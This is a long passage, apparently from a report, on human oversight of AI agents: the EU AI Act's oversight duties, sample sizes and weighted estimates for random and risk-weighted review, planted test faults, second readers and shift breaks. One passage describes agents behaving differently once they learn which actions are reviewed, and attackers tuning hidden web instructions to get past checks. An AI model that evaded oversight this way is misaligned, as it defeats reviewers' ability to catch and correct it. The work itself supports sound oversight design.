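A company can have a person approve an AI agent's actions with no realistic chance of evaluating them, then hold that person responsible for the result. To show that oversight took place, the company would need to know how much of the agent's work the reviewer could have read and what share of faults reviewers catch under the same conditions.

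### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal attempt to make oversight more than a formality. It covers high-risk systems, which include certain systems used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, as well as some safety components of products. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside it. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

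- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar

These abilities correspond quite well to the later steps of the chain, from looking at an action to responding to it. But the article sets no minimum for coverage or catch rate. A provider could supply every tool on the list to an overseer who has time to look at only 2% of the system's decisions. It is debatable whether that would count as "effective" oversight.

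Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the requirement about automation bias is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found no explanation in the legislative history for why it is the only one. They also see a mismatch, because Article 14 places the duty on the provider that builds the system, while the organisation that uses it controls the overseers' workload, training and working conditions, all of which affect the bias. A separate article requires that organisation to choose competent overseers.

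Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a warning. They argue that the law should instead demand measures that make the bias less likely. The evidence on attention supports them, since viewers who knew about the gorilla experiment still missed other unexpected events. They also warn that overseers who become too suspicious will reject good outputs, and that the people affected by those decisions will bear some of the harm.

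Enforcement will be difficult as well. One wrong decision can't show that an overseer relied too much on the system, because a careful person might have made the same mistake. To show a pattern, an authority would need many decisions for which it knows the right answer, and often nobody knows it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button works, but would need an experiment to find out whether anyone would press it in time.

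Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it may not cover some of the settings where a false match does the most harm. Two names in a log, like one, are also weak evidence that anyone evaluated the match, unless the organisation can show that the second person looked at the images before seeing the first person's answer.

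None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, citing delays in the technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in education or biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

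## Choosing which actions a person examines

People can't read everything that agents produce, so someone has to decide which actions a reviewer examines. Choosing them at random avoids verification bias, but it requires a larger sample than many organisations would expect.

### How many actions to read at random

Suppose a share p of an agent's actions is faulty, and a reviewer's catch rate is h. A randomly chosen action is then faulty, and the reviewer notices, with probability ph. The chance that this never happens in n independent draws is (1 − ph)^n, so

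chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − ph)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/(ph). If one action in 1,000 is faulty, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Reviewer's catch rate | Actions to read | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 50% | about 6,000 | 100 hours |
| 13.6% | about 22,000 | 367 hours |

The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. An organisation that believed its reviewers were perfect would plan to read 3,000 actions. If its reviewers were no better than those testers, they would have only a 34% chance of finding a fault. Finding none would be compatible with a fault rate as high as 0.7%, seven times the true rate.

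Planning the sample, or interpreting one in which no faults were found, therefore requires knowing h. Measuring h requires known faults, and a test in which faults are common will probably overstate it, because people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. The formula also assumes that misses are independent. If a certain kind of fault leaves no trace in the material that reviewers open, h is zero for that kind, and reviewers won't find it however large the sample is.

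Smaller audits can work when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick pieces of AI-assisted research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If a quarter of the teams would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. These figures hold only if auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised half, 17 audits at the 25% failure rate would have a 90% chance of finding one, and reaching 99% would take 35.

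A few runs without damage are weak evidence that a task is safe. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports how often an agent did damage when it repeated the same office tasks, such as correcting the price in a contract. On many tasks it did none in eight runs, but the 95% confidence interval for the damage rate on such a task extends to 36.9%. After sixteen runs without damage, the upper limit is 20.6%. On one task the agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs, and at that rate eight runs would show no damage about a third of the time.

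The choice between sampling single actions and whole runs also matters. A reviewer who sees only the posting of a report can't know that the agent added customers' names to it twenty steps earlier. Sampling whole runs solves this, but each run takes longer to read. A reviewer who has time for only part of a run should probably not start at the end. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through, long before its effects became visible.

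### Reading more where the risk is higher

Sampling all actions at the same rate wastes time if some are much more dangerous than others. In stratified sampling, the organisation divides the actions into groups, such as deletions, network requests and routine edits, and draws a random sample from each. It can then read a larger share of the deletions. In risk-weighted sampling, an action's chance of selection rises with its risk score.

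*Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares the software that surrounds AI models in agents, used stratified sampling to choose runs for closer study. For each combination of model and software, the sample contained 20 runs that had earned full marks and 60 that had not. Full-mark runs are worth examining because they can still contain silent defects. The researchers also recorded each run's chance of being sampled, which is needed to estimate how common a problem was among all runs.

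The calculation is simple. Each fault found counts as one divided by the chance that the reviewer would select that action:

estimated number of faults = sum of 1/(chance of selection) over all faults found

An action with a 5% chance of selection stands for 20 like it, so a fault in it counts as 20 faults. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Suppose software flags 500 of an agent's 10,000 actions. Reviewers read all 500, plus a random 5% of the rest:

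| | Actions | Read | Faults found | Each counts as | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 475 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The weighted estimate is 26 faults, 20 of them in unflagged actions. Without the weights, the 7 faults found in 975 actions would give an estimated total of about 72, which is too high because the reviewers read so many flagged actions.

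But the estimate of 20 is based on finding a single fault. If the sample had contained no faults, the estimate would have been zero, and if it had contained two, 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to about 110 unflagged faults. This means the software caught between 5% and 86% of all faults, which is too wide a range to be much help in deciding whether to trust it. Reading 20% of the unflagged actions and finding four faults would also give an estimate of 20, with a narrower interval of 7 to 47, but would take about 32 hours at a minute per action.

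The weights correct for how the organisation chose the actions, but not for faults that reviewers missed in the actions they read. If reviewers recognise 80% of the faults in flagged actions but only 40% in unflagged ones, the best estimate rises from 26 to about 58. Such a gap is plausible when reviewers can see which actions the software flagged, since they will expect the others to be harmless. Mixing the two kinds in one queue without labels should reduce the gap.

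How much a risk score helps depends on how well it predicts faults. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, compared ways of estimating the error rates of six classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, when people can check only a few cases. They measured efficiency by how much smaller the average squared error was than with a random sample of the same size:

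| Classifier and number of cases checked | Stratified | Risk-weighted | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast tumours, 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Company data with 0.44% errors, 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |

A value of 8 means a random sample would need to be about eight times as large to be equally accurate. For the tumours, using the risk score alone did not help and may have made the estimate slightly worse, though the difference from 1 is barely larger than its standard error. Combining both methods usually protected against a poor score. The table shows selected settings from a larger set, so an organisation using these methods for the first time might gain less. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro assume that whoever checks a case always finds the right answer.

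### Keeping some reviews random

Risk-weighted sampling gives a correct estimate on average only if every faulty action has some chance of selection. If reviewers never open actions with low risk scores, the estimate misses any faults among them, and weighting cannot correct this. Very small chances make the estimate unstable, because a single fault found with a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection would count as 5,000 faults. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a standard remedy called defensive sampling, which mixes the risk-weighted draw with an ordinary random one. If every action has at least a 5% chance of selection, no single find counts as more than 20 faults.

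The main reason to spend some review time on actions rated safe is that reviewing flagged actions does not show what the software misses, and it can miss a lot. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) audited rules that automatically label agents' behaviour, and found a kind of behaviour that one rule could not represent. That behaviour made up 10% to 85% of the fault events that the audit could settle.

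The objection to random reviews is that they take a lot of time for each fault they find. In the example, reviewers found one fault per 83 flagged actions and one per 475 unflagged actions. At a minute per action, finding one fault among the unflagged actions takes about eight hours. Reviewers would probably have stopped more harm that week by reading the 475 actions that the software rated most dangerous after the flagged ones. Random reviews are also easy to postpone. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that a surge of flagged actions could greatly lengthen the time until a person reviews and fixes a problem, and under that pressure a manager may well cancel the reviews that seldom find anything.

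This objection is a good reason to keep the random share small, but it doesn't justify dropping it. The decision to concentrate on flagged actions rests on the belief that the software misses little, and the random share is what tests that belief. An organisation can set the share by deciding how many unnoticed faults it could tolerate. For 9,500 unflagged actions, these shares give a 95% chance of finding at least one fault:

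| Faults among the unflagged actions | Share to read, perfect reviewers | Share to read, catch rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 28% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

The share of actions people read can shrink as the volume grows, because the chance of catching a fault depends on the number read. With ten times as many actions and the same fault rate, the 4.9% in the table falls to 0.5%. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, people at Anthropic review about 50 agent runs a week for safety, less than 0.01% of the agents' activity. Fifty random runs a week would add up to 2,600 in a year. If one run in 1,000 contained a serious fault, reviewers who catch every fault they see would have a 93% chance of finding at least one, and reviewers who catch half would have a 73% chance. These figures assume that the agents stay roughly the same all year, which few companies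 could claim at present.

Auditors should not be free to skip a random pick because it looks dull. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors drop most candidates after a first look at the paperwork, but require them to audit any they drew at random.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses random checks to adjust how many other decisions people audit. Each decision by an AI system comes with a confidence score. People audit every decision whose score falls below a threshold, and a random share γ of the rest. An error found in a random check raises the threshold, so people audit more, while an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If the aim is to leave 10% of the errors unaudited and γ is 5%, an error found in a random check raises the threshold 170 times as much as an error found below the threshold lowers it.

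Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors left unaudited stays within (1/η + 1/γ)/N of the target, where η sets how fast the threshold moves and N is the expected number of errors. The proof holds even if the scores are poor, though poor scores mean more reading, up to about 90% of all decisions in this example, which is what purely random auditing would need. A small γ loosens the guarantee. If the system makes 1,000 errors, the 1/γ term allows a deviation of 2 percentage points when the random share (γ) is 5%, and 10 points when it is 1%. With only 26 errors, as in the earlier example, the term allows 77 points at a share of 5%, which is too loose to be useful. For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that limits unaudited errors as a share of all decisions.

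The tests of the method used language models' answers to dangerous requests. People had already labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. On a set of 7,040 answers, the share of unsafe ones that escaped audit was close to the target. On a smaller set of 1,361, two of the method's three variants slightly exceeded the target. Between 21% and 30% of the answers were unsafe, so the tests don't show how well the method would work with an agent that errs once in 1,000 actions.

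The method also assumes that the auditor is always right. If auditors miss half of the errors they review, a system that leaves 10% of its errors unaudited lets through 55% in total, but the method's figures would show only the 10%.

### When selection has to be unpredictable

Random selection has a further advantage if the party under inspection can adapt. Game theorists study this in inspection games, where one side decides when to check and the other decides when to break a rule. If the checks are predictable, the other side can break the rule whenever none is due. Constant checking would prevent violations, but the inspector would then be tempted to save effort by checking less, which would make violations worthwhile again. The usual solution is to check at random, just often enough that the other side gains nothing by breaking the rule.

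Suppose an undetected violation gains b and a detected one costs c. If the inspector checks a share q of cases and recognises a share h of the violations among them, breaking the rule stops paying when

q = b / (h × (b + c))

If the penalty for getting caught is nine times the gain from a violation, an inspector who recognises every violation they check needs to check 10% of cases to deter violations. An inspector who recognises half of them needs to check 20%, and one who recognises 13.6% needs to check 74%. If the share recognised is below b/(b + c), where b is the gain and c is the penalty, even checking every case doesn't deter violations.

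An AI system can adapt to inspection without knowing that it is being inspected. Training on reviewers' ratings can reinforce faults they overlook, so if reviewers habitually checked only the final files, misconduct elsewhere would go unpunished. An agent may also find out during its work which actions people will read, perhaps from a settings file, and behave differently as a result. Attackers who hide instructions in web pages can adapt too, by trying several versions and keeping whichever gets past the checks.

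A fixed model that carries no memory between runs and has no information about the audits can't adapt to them. Its faults are equally common whether or not anyone is checking, so audits can measure and repair them but can't deter them. Reading every twentieth action would then work about as well as choosing actions at random, unless something in the log repeated every twenty actions. Random selection still makes sense because it takes almost no extra effort and the next version of the agent may be different.

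Organisations need to keep only part of the procedure secret. The proof by Gibbs and colleagues covers systems whose behaviour changes in response to past audits, and requires only that the random choice to check a decision be independent of whether the decision is wrong. An agent could know that people read 5% of the actions rated safe, as long as it couldn't tell which ones.

The people who work with agents can adapt. Bodkin and colleagues propose telling researchers about an audit only when the meeting is scheduled, and holding it too soon for them to study work they never understood. A failed audit would stop the release of anything that depends on the work, but shouldn't count against anyone personally. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated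 advice more often. Nobody has tested whether comprehension audits have this effect.

### How much review a reliability target needs

An organisation can also start from the reliability it needs and work out how much people have to read. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, introduce a procedure for this called READY. Agents examined 750 patient records and answered questions such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a scan, and stated how confident they were. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

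share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × clinicians' success rate

The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower end of the confidence interval reached the target.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, two of the 16 systems, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. For them to qualify at a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its errors. By the formula, about 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted answers were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

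No clinician reviewed anything in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the cases right, and recalculated the results for other values:

| Assumed success rate of reviewers | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The two systems are nearly equal if reviewers are perfect, but the gap is very large if reviewers are weaker. As with random audits, the answer depends on a catch rate that nobody has measured. That rate could easily be below 90%, because reviewers see only the cases the agent found hard.

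The amount of review needed also depends on what counts as a success. About 22% of the runs contained a serious procedural flaw, including some that reached a correct answer. When Chatrath and colleagues counted these runs as failures, the average share of cases that needed review, across all systems and targets, rose from 53% to 70%.

Other recent work suggests that selective review can save a good deal of effort. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), a policy that combined AI scores with human checks on some cases cost 35% less than human checks alone when the permitted error rate was 5%, and 39% less when it was 0.01%. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) warns against judging such policies by their savings alone. For a given pair of checks, keeping both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections low may require using the expensive one more often.

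A READY threshold is only as good as the cases used to set it. Chatrath and colleagues had the correct answer to all 750 cases, including those an agent answered with high confidence, but a hospital that used the threshold would stop checking confident answers. READY calls for a new test after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of patients it sees, but somebody has to notice the change. If a new type of patient made the agent confidently wrong, the reviewed cases might not show it, whereas a random sample of the confident answers could.

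## Planted tests, second readers and breaks

Random audits and review thresholds both depend on the share of faults that reviewers catch, but organisations rarely know this share. They can measure it with planted tests, which are known faults inserted into a reviewer's ordinary work. Many airports do this routinely, partly in the hope that screeners who see more threats will get better at finding them.

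### False threats in real luggage

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb. Threat Image Projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag, and screeners who report it learn at once that it was a test. The system also records the share of planted threats each screener catches (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports under EU rules, screeners who score too low must take more training and pass a test before they return to work. American screeners must meet a standard every month.

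Measuring the catch rate calls for fewer planted items than raising it does. A measurement should not change people's behaviour. Evans and colleagues planted so few old mammograms in a clinic's workload that they thought the radiologists' performance was unlikely to change. Raising the catch rate requires enough planted items to change what people expect to see.

A measurement also requires planted items that look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to judge the realism of 600 TIP images from their own airport, where screeners caught 88% of the false threats. About 34% of the images looked unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would leave it. The share was 65% for false threats among loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those inside bags. Unrealistic threats are probably easier to spot, so the 88% is likely too high. If screeners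 caught every unrealistic threat, they caught about 82% of the rest.

Even a realistic image may be easier to find than a weapon that somebody has tried to hide. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them is hard to interpret, but a good TIP score doesn't guarantee that a screener will find real weapons. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, since those who catch more fake threats also do better on a certification test.

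A reviewer's score is imprecise unless it is based on many tests. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 27% to 73%. If they catch 50 of 100, it runs from 40% to 60%. An employer who planted 20 faults a month and retrained everyone who scored below 40% would retrain a reviewer with a true catch rate of 50% about one month in eight.

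### Whether planted targets improve detection

Airports that adopted TIP detected more threats than airports that had not, but much of the performance data is secret. The effects of planted targets are clearer in laboratory experiments.

In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and only one raised the catch rate. With that remedy, people searched 1,000 X-rayed bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a target. Interspersed among these were ten blocks of 40 bags in which half contained a target and people got feedback. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that people then missed rare targets at no higher a rate than common ones. People also raised more false alarms, so their d′ stayed about the same. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people judged how common targets were from the only blocks with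 feedback.

Wolfe later tested newly trained airport screeners with five sets of bags, the fourth of which contained many threats. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, they did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. In this experiment, sensitivity (d′) rose too. But Chen and Howe note that the effect of a high-threat set wears off within a few dozen searches, so a yearly training day would be a poor substitute for regular tests.

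Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compared showing planted targets in a block with scattering them one at a time through the session. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays, on which the students got no feedback. About half the students also saw a block of 50 extra displays, half of them with a T. The others saw 50 extra displays scattered through the session, all with a T. After each extra display, the students learned whether it had contained a T, and a red circle marked any T. Both methods raised the catch rate on ordinary displays by about the same amount, while false alarms stayed at around 2% or less.

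In the second experiment, people searched for two targets, T and O, among Ls and Qs. The more often a target appeared in the planted displays, the more people improved at finding it in ordinary ones. When all the planted displays contained the same target, people got better at finding that target but not the other.

In the third and fourth experiments, one letter was the target in 80% of the planted displays and the other in 20%. Becker and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 people in the third, and gave feedback to only about half of the 81 people in the fourth. These are the catch rates on ordinary displays:

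| | Without planted targets | With planted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Third experiment, both letters | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| Fourth experiment, both letters | 68.7% | 74.4% |
| Fourth experiment, letter planted more often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Fourth experiment, letter planted less often | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The three-point gain in the last row could easily be chance.

The eye movements help explain why the benefit was specific. People looked first at letters that resembled the more frequently planted target, such as Ls when that target was a T. They failed to look at the target in 12.5% of the displays that contained one, down from 17.8%. But when they correctly concluded that there was no target, they had inspected no more letters than before.

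Planted targets raised the catch rate whether or not people got feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that this is mainly because planting targets makes people believe they are more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because people who received it caught 75% of targets overall and the rest caught 68%. That comparison is weak evidence because it includes the blocks without planted targets, where nobody got feedback, and the gap was not reliably smaller in those blocks. The feedback group may have been better at searching to begin with. Feedback also seemed to help people find the letter that was planted less often, but the evidence is a one-sided test that was barely significant.

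Planted items probably don't have to match the real ones exactly. In Wolfe's 2007 experiment, the planted guns and knives differed from the ones people had to find afterwards. Chen and Howe describe a test in which a common tool helped people find a rarer tool, but a water bottle in 44% of the bags did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

### Planting faults in an agent's work

If reviewers of AI behave like these students, planting unrequested uploads will mainly make them better at finding uploads. It may do nothing to help them notice a script that quietly widens its own permissions. The planted set therefore has to resemble the agent's real failures, including ones that nobody has seen yet.

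An organisation can't plant copies of a failure it hasn't seen, but it could plant varied examples of a broad category, such as actions the user did not request. Becker and colleagues think a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might improve the detection of weapons in general, though they did not test this. Using varied examples may work less well for code, where two unrequested actions can look completely different.

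Another approach is to teach reviewers what harmless work looks like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted items and then searched simulated luggage effectively. A code reviewer could study what sales-report scripts normally do, so that an upload stands out. But agents' harmless work probably varies much more than the contents of hand luggage.

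An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch unfamiliar kinds of fault. It could plant faults such as uploads and deleted tests for several months, then plant a kind it has never used before. The difference in catch rates would show how much of the reviewers' skill is specific to the familiar faults. Each kind is new to a reviewer only once, so the organisation would need to combine results from a whole team.

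Planted faults also take up reviewers' time. If one real action in 1,000 is faulty, making faults appear more common takes this many tests:

| Share of faulty actions that reviewers see | Planted faults per 1,000 real actions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9 |
| 10% | 110 |
| 25% | 332 |

In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, the planted targets raised the share of displays with a T to 25%. A more modest scheme might add 110 planted faults to every 1,000 real actions, which would take reviewers almost two hours to check at a minute each. Suppose one real action in 1,000 is faulty, and the planted faults raise the catch rate from 70.5% to 78.9%, as for the letter planted more often. Reviewers would then catch 0.084 more real faults per 1,000 actions. If they spent the same time reading 110 more real actions instead, they would catch about 0.078 more.

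By this estimate, an organisation that reads only part of its agents' work could gain almost as much by reading more of it as by planting test faults. Planting might do better when real faults are very rare, because each letter appeared in 10% of the students' displays at the start, so they had a smaller low-prevalence effect to overcome. Unlike extra reading, planting also measures the catch rate.

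A good score on planted faults can create false confidence. If reviewers catch 90% of planted faults but only 50% of real ones, a random audit planned around the 90% rate to have a 95% chance of finding a real fault has only an 81% chance.

Planted actions must also stay harmless when a reviewer approves them. Anthropic's experiment ensured this by changing only the text of the permission prompt. Planting a fault in finished code is riskier. If the reviewer misses the fault, somebody still has to remove it before release, even when the company's software publishes approved code automatically. Planting the fault in a separate copy of the code would be safer.

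Reviewers should find out quickly that a fault was planted, or they may shut down the agent or undo good work. The organisation must also leave planted faults out of its estimates of the agent's error rate. Reviewers who have seen many tests could dismiss a real attack as another test.

Researchers have already used planted faults to test people who oversee AI, including Anthropic's testers and the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming tasks. There is much less evidence that planting faults improves oversight. Participants in the programming tasks did better after seeing what they had missed, but practice could explain the improvement. Neither study tested a continuing scheme like TIP, in which some reviewers would get planted faults during months of ordinary work and others would not.

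### What a second reader adds

A second reader is useful only for faults that the first one misses. If each misses a share m of the faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

A correlation of 0 means the two readers' misses are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they miss exactly the same faults. If each reader misses 40% of faults, both miss 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% at a correlation of 0. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 28%, so adding the second reader reduces misses by only half as much.

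*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people repeat their own misses. Each person saw each display twice, usually with many other displays in between. In one set of difficult displays, people missed 41% of targets the first time, 36% the second time and 20% both times. If the misses were unrelated, people would have missed 15% both times, and the correlation between first and second misses works out at roughly 0.2. Most of the misses were therefore random. This is encouraging for double reading, though two people could differ more or less than one person does across two viewings.

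A second look helps less when the target is hard to see. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, used displays with two targets. When both stood out from the background, repeated misses were about as common as chance would predict. When one was faint, people missed the same target twice in 12.8% of displays, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. In an agent's work, the equivalent of a faint target might be a command that looks harmless unless the reader opens another file, and a second reader who sees the same screen will probably miss it too.

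Breast screening provides the largest test of double reading by two different people. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists read without knowing each other's decision. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers another 82, an increase of 13%. False alarms rose by 23%, from 2,312 to 2,842. The second readers examined about 1,200 mammograms for each additional cancer they found.

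The Dutch figures also give a rough estimate of the correlation. There were 866 cancers, including those that appeared before the next screening. The first readers missed 29% of them, and both readers missed 19%. If second readers were as good as first readers, the correlation between their misses was about 0.54. This probably overstates the shared errors, because some of the cancers may not have been visible at the time. The first readers may also have been less careful because they knew a colleague would read the same images.

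The Spanish study *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* came to a less favourable conclusion about double reading, which found 148 cancers among 28,636 women, against 137 with single reading. The detection rates did not differ significantly, although the difference in sensitivity (94.8% against 87.8%) was significant. Double reading found 8% more cancers, which is less than the Dutch 13% but does not contradict it. Coolen and colleagues point out that their study was larger and that the Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, while the Spanish one first tried to settle disagreements.

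The choice of second reader also matters. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, double reading raised average sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%. Two of the eight radiologists were breast specialists, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader detected.

An organisation with a fixed number of hours might have to choose between second readers and planted tests. Chen and Howe compared the two in a simulation of breast screening. In one arrangement, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image and used the time saved to read planted images, which all contained a target. Others checked what that person flagged. The planted images raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%, which works out at about 71 planted images for every 100 real ones.

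With simulated tumours, the planted images led people to find more targets but nearly tripled their false alarms, to around 20%, and d′ did not improve. With letters, there was weak evidence that d′ improved. Chen and Howe advised against trying planted images in a clinic. The comparison with double reading is imprecise because only 14 students did the initial double readings in each experiment, but it gives no reason to replace second readers with planted tests.

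Two readers can also do better than one reader who reports more. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 1 catches 50% of faults and raises false alarms on 2.3% of harmless actions. If two such reviewers make unrelated judgements and either can stop an action, together they catch 75% of faults and raise false alarms on 4.5% of harmless actions. A single reviewer with the same d′, but lenient enough to raise that many false alarms, would catch 62% of faults.

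### Making readers differ

The obvious way to reduce shared misses is to give the readers different questions. Suppose half of an agent's faults stop the code from working and half are unrequested actions. A reader who checks whether the code works catches 80% of the first kind and 10% of the second, while a reader who looks for unrequested actions does the reverse. If their misses are otherwise unrelated, two readers catch:

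| | Both check whether the code works | Each has a different question |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that stop the code from working | 96% | 82% |
| Unrequested actions | 19% | 82% |
| All faults | 57.5% | 82% |

Each reader in this example catches 45% of all faults alone, so the difference comes entirely from what they look for. The percentages are invented, but the question a reader is given may have an effect this large, since the radiologists marking lung nodules overlooked a breast mass. The organisation gives up some protection against broken code in return, which may be acceptable if automatic tests already catch much of it.

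In *Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024) built a model from about 3.2 million screening examinations in Sweden, England and Norway and used it to simulate different ways of pairing radiologists. In the simulations, radiologists with opposite catch rates or false alarm rates did no better together than random pairs. Pairing those with similar false alarm rates slightly reduced false alarms, from 4.74% to 4.50% in the Swedish data, without significantly changing the catch rate.

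But in the model, each radiologist has one overall tendency to flag cancers, and each cancer has one level of difficulty. A cancer that is hard for one radiologist is hard for all of them, so the model can't represent two radiologists who tend to miss different kinds of cancer. The results are evidence against pairing a strict reviewer with a lenient one, but they don't show whether a security expert and a database expert would make a good pair.

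Readers can also differ in what they open and in what order. One could start with the log and the other with the finished files, or they could read the files in opposite orders so that no file comes last for both. Reversing the order of whole cases did not help in the English mammogram trial. Neither reader should see the other's verdict or the agent's own summary before deciding. The EU's two-person rule for biometric identification requires separate checks but doesn't require the two people to look for different things.

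### Breaks and rotation

Shorter shifts can help only as much as detection declines during longer ones. The half-hour break in Mackworth's clock test restored detection completely, so a simple calculation can show the largest benefit to expect. Suppose the catch rate falls steadily for half an hour, then stays level, and recovers fully whenever the reviewer changes to other work:

| Fall in the first half hour | Average over two hours without a break | Average with half-hour shifts |
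|---|---|---|
| From 85% to 75% | 76% | 80% |
| From 70% to 50% | 53% | 60% |
| None | Same | Same |

The first two rows use declines from laboratory monitoring tasks. The English mammogram readers were closer to the last row. Shorter shifts may therefore add several percentage points when someone watches an agent's commands scroll past, but almost nothing when they work through a queue at their own pace.

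Breaks also reduce how much a reviewer examines. A reviewer who rested for half an hour after every half hour of reviewing would see half as many actions, and would lose far more catches than the higher catch rate could add. Two people can avoid this loss by taking turns reviewing and doing other useful work in between.

Rotation creates its own problem when the new reviewer doesn't know what the agent has already done. Bainbridge's plant operators avoided this by arriving early. If a new reviewer needs ten minutes to catch up at the start of each half-hour shift, a third of the shift is lost, and the reviewer may still misjudge a command whose danger depends on an earlier step. It makes more sense to change reviewers between an agent's tasks than in the middle of one.

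Becker and colleagues suggest that planted tests could show when a reviewer's performance is slipping and they need a break. Detecting such a decline in one person would take more tests than most reviewers will ever see. An organisation would need about 290 planted faults early in the shift and another 290 late in it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%. It could collect that many results across a large team and use them to set everyone's shift length, but it could not tell from a few missed tests that one reviewer was tired that afternoon.

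## Software that directs a reviewer's attention

Software can point reviewers to suspicious places, set how much human reading each item gets, or take over routine decisions. Planted tests, second readers and breaks, by contrast, leave reviewers to decide where to look. Radiologists have decades of experience with software that points to suspicious places.

### Marks on a mammogram

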